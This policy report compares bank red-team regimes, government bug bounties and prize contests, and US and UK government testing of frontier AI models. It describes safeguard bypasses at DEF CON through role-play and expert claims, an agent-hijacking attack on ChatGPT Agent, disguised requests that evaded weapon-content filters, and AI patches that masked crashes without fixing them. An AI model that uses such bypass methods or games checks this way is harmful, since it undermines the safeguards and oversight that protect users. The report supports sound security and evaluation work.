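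A tester may still hesitate to inform on a client. Accreditation is probably the stronger deterrent, because a firm that loses it loses all its CBEST clients at once. The Bank of England now urges banks to change testers between tests and will question those that don't. Rotation reduces the temptation to please a regular customer, but it requires a larger pool of qualified firms.

Attacking live systems can cause an outage. The control group can halt a CBEST test at any time, and the accreditation rules exist partly to keep clumsy testers away from important systems. EU testers must build in a way to shut down their tools, and afterwards they must remove malicious software and delete stolen passwords. If something breaks, the bank remains fully responsible under DORA. This gives the control group a strong reason to be cautious, perhaps more cautious than a realistic test allows.

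### What is missing for frontier AI

A frontier AI company could commission a very similar attack on its own network. It has servers, passwords and help desks like a bank, and some security firms already sell red teaming to AI developers. CREST publishes guidance for testing financial firms with or without a regulator's involvement. But an AI company that hires a red team without a regulator can leave out the systems it is worried about, keep the report to itself and postpone the repairs.

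CBEST works differently because the regulator has power over the bank for other reasons and will keep supervising it after the test. Neither the US government's testing centre at NIST nor UK AISI can order a developer to accept a red team, insist on including a live system that the developer wants to exclude, or follow up a repair plan for a year. A voluntary agreement could copy every step of the CBEST process, but the company could leave when the findings became embarrassing.

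Accreditation is also missing for half of the work. People with CREST certificates for breaking into networks could already test an AI company's network, but regulators have no equivalent scheme for people who poison training data or get around a model's refusals. If such a team finds nothing, an official cannot easily tell whether the model is secure or the testers were weak. A scheme may also be hard to sustain, because banks provide accredited firms with regular work but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

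The intelligence phase would need changes as well. Banks have been attacked for decades, so the intelligence firm has plenty of evidence to work from. Thefts of frontier models by leading states are much rarer, if any have happened at all, so more of the scenarios would have to be forward-looking. Scale is another difficulty. The EU's minimum external red team is three people for 12 weeks, whereas RAND's SL4 attacker has a hundred people for a year. Leg-ups make up some of the difference by giving the testers access that a state would have spent months obtaining, but the testers then cannot tell whether the company would have noticed those months of work.

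European law may already apply indirectly to some AI companies. A DORA test can include outside suppliers whose technology supports a bank's critical functions, and the bank must then arrange for the supplier to take part. If those functions depended on a frontier model, the test could include the model's developer. But the red team would be looking for a way to disrupt the bank, and might never test the systems where the developer stores the model's weights.

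## Bounties and prizes in Hack the Pentagon and the AI Cyber Challenge

A bank taking a CBEST test hires two accredited firms for most of a year and pays them regardless of what they find. Governments have also tried paying only for results. In a bug bounty, an organisation lets outsiders look for flaws in its systems and pays the first person to report each one. In a prize competition, it sets a task, scores the entrants and pays the best. Either way, the buyer doesn't have to decide beforehand who is likely to succeed.

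The US Defense Department ran the federal government's first bug bounty in 2016. From 2023 to 2025 its research agency, DARPA, offered prizes for AI systems that could find and repair software flaws on their own.

### Hack the Pentagon

Companies such as Facebook and Twitter were already paying bounties in January 2016, when the Defense Digital Service, a technology team inside the Department of Defense, won approval for a pilot. It ran from 18 April to 12 May. The pilot covered five public websites, including defense.gov, according to the department's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016). It excluded the department's critical networks.

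Attacking a government website is normally a crime, so the department gave participants legal consent to use specific techniques against the five sites. Its lawyers also had to work out how to handle background checks and whether government employees could collect bounties, according to *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* by the US Digital Service (USDS), the White House technology unit that supported the pilot.

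The Department of Defense hired HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. HackerOne recruited the hackers, subcontracted the background checks, sorted the reports and paid the rewards. It also reassured hackers who suspected that the department wanted their personal details for a database. The department kept a team on standby to fix the reported flaws and had a procedure for responding if a hacker went outside the agreed scope.

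HackerOne signed up 1,410 people, and about 250 of them submitted at least one report. The first report arrived after 13 minutes, and HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon* counts nearly 200 after six hours. Of the 1,189 reports submitted by the end, only 138 (about 12%) described a real flaw that nobody had reported before. Earlier penetration tests had missed all 138. Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites* says payments ranged from $100 to $15,000 and the department fixed most of the flaws within two days. The department later fixed the rest.

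The contract cost $150,000, or less than $1,100 per flaw, and about half of the money went to the hackers. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because the department never commissioned the audit and the $150,000 excludes its own staff's time. An auditor can also list what it examined, whereas a bounty leaves no reliable record of what nobody checked.

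In June 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced a permanent programme. The department planned bounties for its other branches and incentives for contractors to open their systems to testing. It also drafted a policy that would let anyone report a flaw without fear of prosecution, even when no bounty was running. Later that year USDS reported that two more bounties were being planned and that the renewed HackerOne contract would serve as a model for the whole government.

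### Fifty minutes with a chatbot

In August 2023, people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to break AI models. The White House had announced the event in May, and its science office helped design the challenge (Mislove, 2023, *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as model suppliers and says Microsoft also took part. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that it took White House involvement to get the companies there.

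Participants chose from 21 challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting a model to invent a law. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of their attempts for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that bad arithmetic was the easiest failure to produce, with a 76% success rate.

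The event showed that people could get past safeguards with ordinary conversation, by asking for a story or claiming to be an expert, but it could not show which company's model was safest. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' caveats that the data did not identify the vendors, and that some vendors supplied research models with little safety training while others added extra protections. Judges also disagreed about what counted as a failure, for instance when a model rated doctors as more valuable than people in other professions. And a model that resisted attacks for 50 minutes might still have failed against someone with a month.

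Later events had a narrower scope or ran longer. At DEF CON in 2024, participants practised reporting flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024). *To Err is AI* (2024), a case study of that event, argues that the idea of a "vulnerability" does not always suit systems whose answers vary randomly. NIST's public pilot the same year, described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), enrolled 457 people. In 2025 UK AISI and the security firm Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models.

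### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge with the health research agency ARPA-H, and wanted it to produce a tool that would keep finding flaws after the contest ended. The agencies asked teams to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds flaws in open-source software, proves they are real and repairs them without human help.

The organisers copied real projects and planted flaws in the copies. *SoK*, a study of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), lists 24 projects, including the file-transfer tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and several pieces of medical software. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Some challenges gave the systems a whole codebase, and others gave them a recent change to one. The systems could score in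 four ways.

| Submission | What the system had to produce | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A repair that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A report linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs, so a patch that blocked one malicious input but let another through would fail. A system that gave wrong answers half the time on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge, whereas a busy software maintainer would be much less forgiving.

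AI companies supplied much of what the teams needed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft gave cloud credits for the semifinal. In the scored round, each system could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. DARPA (2024) put the total prize money at $29.5 million. The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Teams had to agree to release their systems as open source to accept a prize.

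### What the final measured

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in 2024 and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal. A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so some accounts give lower percentages.

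Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with 392.8 points. The security firm Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team and the organisers, attribute most of the gap to reliability. The systems of Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori stopped scoring partway through, probably because the Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Even so, Theori would have come second without its penalty for wrong answers.

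The same study tried standard tools on the planted flaws. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs to make it fail, could find 34 of the 63. Given a proof of each flaw, a simple AI agent could repair 31. A team that ran such tools reliably and did nothing else would have finished in the top three. Language models still helped six of the systems each find between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, often because they could read a recent code change and work out what it had broken.

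DARPA's most quoted cost figure for the AI Cyber Challenge is about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle, so a single flaw could count several times. The seven systems spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. They found 72 different flaws, planted and real, so the total comes to about $5,000 per flaw. This is a rough estimate, because the systems duplicated one another's work and the total leaves out the prizes and two years of development.

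The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these and 11 patches, which were all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that handled the reports to maintainers, then reproduced 27 issues. Woeste, who works at OSTIF, explains in *Hack to the Future* that some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. Apache POI, for example, warns users to expect any kind of error when processing a document, so triggering one does not count as a security flaw. Maintainers had already fixed some of the others.

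Wrong patches are a bigger worry. Among the more accurate systems, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. Two AI agents that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison got 38% to 46% wrong. Some of the agents' patches hid a crash without fixing its cause, for instance by capping the number of times a faulty loop could run. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) describes a separate review of 630 AI-written patches, in which people found that 20% to 40% were wrong although they had passed every automated check.

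### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams published their code, as the rules required, but when Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the systems in *OSS-CRS* more than half a year after the final, they found them "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each depended on the competition's cloud setup, which the organisers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not take on a new project without its original environment. Some teams had since produced versions or instructions for running their systems on a single computer.

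Chin and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft built a common framework that lets such systems run on ordinary machines. They moved the winning system onto it and found 10 new flaws, three of them severe, in eight projects. In April 2026 the framework moved permanently to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed body that had advised the competition. By the time Woeste wrote, Team Atlanta had used it to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and maintainers had fixed nine. FuzzingBrain, the system that came fourth, found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36.

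These are useful results for tools that seemed to have stalled a few months earlier. However, they came mostly from the original teams, so they are weak evidence that ordinary maintainers have adopted the tools. The tools also face new competition from AI companies. In November, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* on an OpenAI model built to find and patch flaws.

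### What the money encourages

A bounty hunter earns nothing for coming second or for a search that fails. Suppose an easy flaw pays $500, takes five hours to find and offers a 50% chance of being first. The hunter can expect $50 an hour. A hard flaw that pays $15,000, takes 400 hours and offers a 30% chance of success is worth about $11 an hour. The buyer would have to offer nearly $67,000 to make it equally attractive. These numbers are invented, but the Pentagon's average payment was only about $540, and the rush of reports in the first six hours suggests that many people started with whatever was quickest to check.

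Finding easy flaws is useful if those flaws are the problem. Red teams keep getting into British banks through weak passwords and unpatched computers, and a crowd is a cheap way to find similar mistakes on a public website.

Bounties also need someone to reject bad reports. HackerOne and the department discarded more than 1,000 in less than a month. AI has since made plausible reports almost effortless to write, but checking them still takes experts' time. The curl project closed its bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, as Chin and colleagues recount. The AI Cyber Challenge handled this problem well by giving the most credit for working repairs and requiring proof that a flaw was real. OSTIF then had specialists reproduce each finding before maintainers heard about it, which also needs funding.

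A large prize can justify two years of work on a general tool, which a $500 bounty would not. It also lets the sponsor back several approaches at once. But the teams built their tools to score well in the competition and to run on the computers that DARPA provided. After the prizes were awarded, nobody had a duty to keep the software working as cloud services and AI models changed. However, DARPA and ARPA-H set aside a further $1.4 million, about 5% of the main prize fund, for putting the technology into real software.

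Companies have since supplied some of the money. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The grants are for open-source security in general, so they don't guarantee the upkeep of any particular prize-winning system.

### Why neither suits an AI company's own network

An AI company could sensibly offer bounties for flaws in its public website or for ways around a model's refusals. To test whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model's weights, it would do better to pay a private team for its time. A team that spent months on such an attempt and failed would earn nothing from a bounty, even though its failure might be the most valuable thing the company could learn.

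An AI company would also have difficulty authorising a similar bounty programme. The Pentagon could invite 1,410 people because it was exposing five websites that anyone could already visit. A serious test of an AI company would need to cover employees, offices and internal servers, and perhaps give participants some inside knowledge of the defences. The company couldn't safely give a crowd that much freedom, and its security staff would struggle to tell participants from real intruders. A hostile state might also pay someone much more than the company would for a route to the weights.

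A prize competition also needs a fair test, which is hard to design for a company's security. DARPA could give seven teams identical copies of a program and score them against flaws whose location it already knew. Nobody can copy a company's staff and their habits for each team, or score the teams against a known list of the company's real weaknesses. DARPA could also publish the code and results afterwards, whereas an AI company would want to keep both secret, at least until it had made the repairs.

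## The US testing centre and its voluntary agreements with AI companies

An AI company may lend an unreleased model to a government laboratory even if it would never open its systems to a crowd of bounty hunters. In the United States, that laboratory is CAISI, a small testing centre at NIST. Its testers have found serious flaws, and developers have repaired them. But CAISI cannot make anyone act on its results, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its reports on individual models.

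### Three names

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and, according to IFP, shifted its mandate towards national security and foreign AI. A month later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it more work. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* counts seventeen tasks, including security research, voluntary standards and comparisons of American and foreign models. The plan says agencies "should" do these things, so none is a legal duty.

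The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, probably because of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, explains that NASA is changing its own communications to match the order. NIST had replaced "AI" with "SI" on the centre's careers page by 30 September. The same page says the seventeen tasks remain in force, so only the vocabulary seems to have changed.

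The 2025 change was more substantial because it altered which risks came first, but the centre kept testing new models. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, cites two people familiar with the centre who said this work had continued since the Biden years. The agreements with companies therefore survived a change of president, which was far from certain when the centre still had "safety" in its name.

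### What a company agrees to

The centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release, joint research on testing, and feedback to the developer on possible improvements. The centre later renegotiated both agreements to fit its new mandate. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. (It also has an agreement with Scale AI, a firm that tests models commercially.)

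A developer often supplies a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense because a model that refuses a dangerous request reveals little about what it could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards or stole its weights. The testers give it tasks in the areas that worry the government most, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping with biological and chemical weapons. According to Cybersecurity Dive, officials from other agencies can take part through an interagency task force, including in classified settings. Classified tests can use knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers that the government would not share with a company.

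Finally, the centre tells the developer what it found. When NIST announced the 2026 agreements, it referred to "voluntary product improvements", and developers are indeed free to decline them. If the testers found an alarming ability the day before a launch, they could warn the developer and other agencies, but they could not delay the release.

The companies still have reasons to take part. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said companies could not run tests tied to national security on their own. Taking part may also help a company show customers and Congress that it is behaving responsibly, and the company gives up little because it keeps control of the release.

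Outsiders find it hard to judge how demanding the tests are. When the 2026 agreements came out, Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, argued that the centre should publish what it was testing for as well as whom it was testing with. Later in May, the Commerce Department instead took down the web page describing the three new agreements, without explanation.

### What the testers found

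By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. That is a lot for an organisation of its size, but the number doesn't measure what the evaluations changed. The best public evidence that they changed anything comes from September 2025, when NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of the results.

OpenAI's case concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. Early access helped the centre's staff learn how the system was built, and they then attacked the released product. They found two previously unreported security flaws. In some circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into.

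OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The government team got past those protections by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

The attack needed both network and machine-learning skills, which is a good argument for putting specialists in both fields on one team. OpenAI could repair the weakness in a day because it lay in the system around the model and not in the model's own abilities. The early access still mattered, but the attack was on a released product, and users were exposed until the centre found it. The case is therefore weaker evidence for pre-deployment testing than it first appears.

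Anthropic gave the American and British centres access to several versions of the filters it uses to block help with dangerous weapons, and to versions of its models that lacked some protections. The testers found ways to mislead early filters and to disguise forbidden material so that the filters missed it. One technique worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of patching the weakness. Anthropic described months of repeated attacks and repairs, but gave no repair time comparable to OpenAI's single day. It also did not separate the two governments' work, so outsiders cannot tell how much the American centre contributed.

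These accounts all come from the centre and the companies it tested, which chose what to disclose and had reason to pick cases that ended well. A joint announcement would be unlikely to mention a flaw that a company had declined to fix. Even so, the accounts are detailed enough to show that the centre's staff could find flaws that the developers' own engineers had missed or dismissed.

More recent evidence is less favourable to the centre. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found some that the companies left out, perhaps because the tests were classified. But the documents give no evidence that American government testing improved the models.

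### Testing without a decision

The centre also has to compete inside the government to get its findings noticed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, the parent department of NIST and the centre, used its power to keep models off the market by imposing export controls on Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do.

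Transformer nevertheless concluded that the evaluations had little influence on what happened. It describes a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials afterwards, while Bessent and Wiles pressed for a way to restore access.

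The fact that the centre tested a model before a delay therefore does not show that the centre caused the delay. Under CBEST, the officials who receive a red team's report can also require repairs. The American centre gives its results to people who may also be considering trade, politics and relations with a particular company, and who have no duty to explain how much the results influenced their decisions. Executive Order 14409 also gives the NSA a role in assessing models' hacking capabilities.

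### Ten million dollars, and a loan

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes the wording for the centre as "up to $10,000,000", so it could receive less. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating agencies' technology. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so people who follow the centre usually put its 2026 budget at about $15 million.

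The table sets out the figures that now compete in the debate.

| Figure | Annual amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Law |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | About $5 million | Spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Passed by a House committee |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | Think-tank estimate |
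| Administration's fiscal 2027 request | $27 million | Awaiting Congress |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | Think-tank estimate |
| Amendment to the Act by its sponsor | $100 million | Withdrawn |

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* builds the $27 million from an $11 million base and an increase of $16 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The money would create 34 posts, two of them for senior specialists in offensive hacking. (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the total as $28 million.)

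NIST's performance target in the request was to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. A few months later the administration halted the publication of such reports, so the centre could test twice as many models and still have no published reports to count towards its target.

IFP worked from the tasks upwards. It grouped those in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's 2025 announcement into four areas, estimated the staff needed for each, and checked its numbers against UK AISI and conversations with people at leading evaluation organisations. It assumed a salary of $195,200 and multiplied by 1.8 for other employment costs, which makes about $350,000 per person. The full programme came to:

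- $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government
- $24.6 million to develop tests and standards
- $13.7 million to monitor AI progress and run the tests
- $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries

These add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 people at that rate. Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to as much as $84 million. The $26 million version would cover basic tests for the main dangers but drop many secondary tasks and leave little time for work with companies or foreign partners.

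The method is reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on guesses about staffing. IFP concedes that a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It also sets computing at only 8% of staff and overhead costs, which could prove too low as models take on tasks that run for days. The estimate covers everything on the administration's list, so a sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still argue for a shorter list.

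Low salaries may be as serious a problem as total funding. NIST's request offers $143,913 or $169,279 for most technical posts, which is 13% to 26% below what IFP assumed, and AI companies pay far more. The centre would struggle to grow quickly at those salaries even if Congress supplied the money.

None of the increase had arrived by early December 2026. On 1 September, Congress passed a stopgap funding law that runs until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps generally keep agencies' funding at the previous year's rate. Because the loan was meant to last only through fiscal 2026, the centre may have started fiscal 2027 with about a third less money than the year before, unless NIST made up the difference. All six teams on its careers page were closed to new applicants at the end of September.

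Congress was still working on the regular spending bills. The House version would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725 million, about 14% less than in 2026 and close to the administration's request. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five funding bills on 12 November and has written its own version of the bill that covers NIST. The two chambers have to agree on one text. Any increase for the centre would come while the rest of the institute was shrinking.

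The administration can add to the centre's resources without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can shift roughly 70% of the institute's main research account, and the Commerce Department has a separate fund for one-off expenses. Staff borrowed from other agencies could help for a while. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. The foundation might pay for fellowships, but the centre would look less independent if the firms it tests donated.

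### The AI Security and Innovation Act

No statute requires the centre to exist, and a Commerce Secretary could change its mandate again as easily as Lutnick did. In June 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), that would establish the centre in law. The committee's text would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

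The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the present voluntary arrangement almost unchanged. Companies could enter agreements for classified or unclassified tests, but the centre's director would have no regulatory or enforcement power. The centre could publish information from a company only with the company's consent, and no level of government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. This protection should make companies more willing to share information, but a regulator who learned of a danger through the centre might have to establish it again from other evidence.

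Some provisions would strengthen the centre. The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which would narrow the pay gap for a few crucial staff. The director could also publish evaluations at their discretion.

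But the text does not require publication, and it does not give the director a fixed term or protection from dismissal. A White House that disliked a report could still pressure or replace the director. The law would make it harder to abolish the centre quietly, but the centre would still be open to much of the pressure it faced in 2026. The law would also expire after five years.

The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to 0. Members added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million a year "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte admitted nobody yet knew the right figure. A House spending ceiling also reportedly limited the bill to $20 million.

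The bill would only authorise that sum, and later spending bills would still have to provide the money. The amount is also less than the administration requested for 2027. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in January.

### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed Burns four days later. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. A director who comes from one of the companies being tested has a conflict of interest, but this was known when the centre made the appointment. The usual remedy is to keep the director out of decisions about the former employer.

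Fall took over and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director, so the centre has no full-time leader to negotiate with companies or argue for its results.

In June, between those two departures, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of individual models, though testing continued. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the national cyber director and the president's science adviser in a letter to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supports the NSA's new role and argues that the centre and the agency should work together. He cites the centre's public work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had significant security weaknesses. Businesses choosing a model could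 use that warning, and other researchers could build on the tests.

The centre has fair reasons to withhold some results. A detailed report can help attackers before a developer has fixed the flaw, and companies may stop giving the centre access to unreleased models if embarrassing findings become public. Neither reason justifies a general halt to publication. In their September 2025 accounts, NIST and the companies described flaws usefully without giving instructions for exploiting them. The centre also doesn't risk losing access to Chinese models that anyone can download, since it can test them without the developer's cooperation.

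The centre still publishes some guidance. On 24 November it issued a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure the extra ability a person gains from AI. Such guidance helps other testers do better work, but it contains no information about the particular model a hospital or software firm is about to buy.

### Closer to the White House

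In November an Associated Press investigation, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), found that officials had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The finding relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the article does not name the office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Formally, the centre still reports to the director of NIST.

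Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Staff could do this without falsifying anything, by delaying a report until after a product launch or asking for more tests when a result was unwelcome. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect because it leaves fewer records for Congress or an inspector to examine.

Others see an opportunity, because a centre with access to the president's circle might get more money and have its results heard. The president's office has taken a growing interest in the subject, and in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The export-control episode supports this view, since the people who made the decision worked in or near the White House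 and the centre had only a marginal role in the discussion.

Both accounts could be right, because influence and independence are separate problems. The centre clearly lacked influence in June. However, the White House that could now provide it also dismissed Burns, and the same administration stopped the reports. That record makes the critics' reading more likely for now. The House bill offers a better version of the same access, because it would give the director the right to send findings openly to the National Security Council.

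UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Companies still credit UK AISI by name with finding weaknesses in their models. ABC News puts the British centre's budget at about eight times that of the American one. Transformer, which counts the loan, says the British centre has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

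## The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023 to do much the same work as the American centre. It has far more money and staff, and better connections inside government. But it has no more legal power over the companies, and in September 2026 a request from the White House interrupted its access to their newest models.

### Recruiting from the companies it tests

The institute began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The AI Security Institute says it was designed "like a startup in the government", with official authority but the speed and expertise of a private firm. According to DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026), it has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The headcount excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams.

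Several of the institute's first leaders came from companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

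People who have worked inside an AI company have a good idea of where its safeguards are likely to be weak, but they may also have friends there or hope to go back. The British government has treated this experience as a qualification, whereas Collin Burns lost the directorship of the American centre partly because he had worked at Anthropic. The British policy seems better for a body that needs rare skills.

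The institute is unlikely to match what AI companies pay, so it offers candidates influence. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. For a long time Leung was the most direct link, because Leung also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce.

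By then Henry de Zoete had replaced Beaumont as director, and by October Irving had left the post of chief scientist. An organisation that gets much of its influence from a few well-connected people can lose some of that influence when they leave. But the new leaders still write to the prime minister. At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham* as the institute's directors.

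### From a ministry to the prime minister's office

In July 2026 Burnham's new government abolished DSIT. It moved responsibility for the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government*). The AI Taskforce, under Lord Vallance, sits in the same office and directs the government's AI strategy, including AI adoption across the public sector.

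Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, worried about the disruption. He said such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. The minister who replied pointed out that AI now had a dedicated minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet.

The move also raises the question that critics have asked about the American centre's informal reporting to the White House. An office that wants hospitals and ministries to adopt AI quickly may not welcome a finding that a popular model is easy to misuse. The British arrangement is at least public and formal, so Parliament knows which ministers to question. Questioning the institute itself has proved harder. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete in a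 letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026). In July the committee had asked for a meeting. It waited almost two months for an answer and was then offered a date when its members would be away.

The institute's other important link is with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their computers. When the government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025, the science secretary wrote to Parliament about its new focus. That letter, DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*, describes the NCSC as the national technical authority for cyber security, including the security of AI. This suggests a sensible division of labour in which the institute can measure how well a new model hacks, and the NCSC can turn the result into advice for companies that have no access to the model before its release. Transformer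 cites this partnership as one reason the British institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

The letter also asked Parliament to consider dangers from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. The institute therefore still studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, and how to control those that do not.

### Eight times the budget, or six?

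The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. That is about eight times the American centre's budget according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer. The ratios differ mainly because only Transformer counts the American centre's temporary loan.

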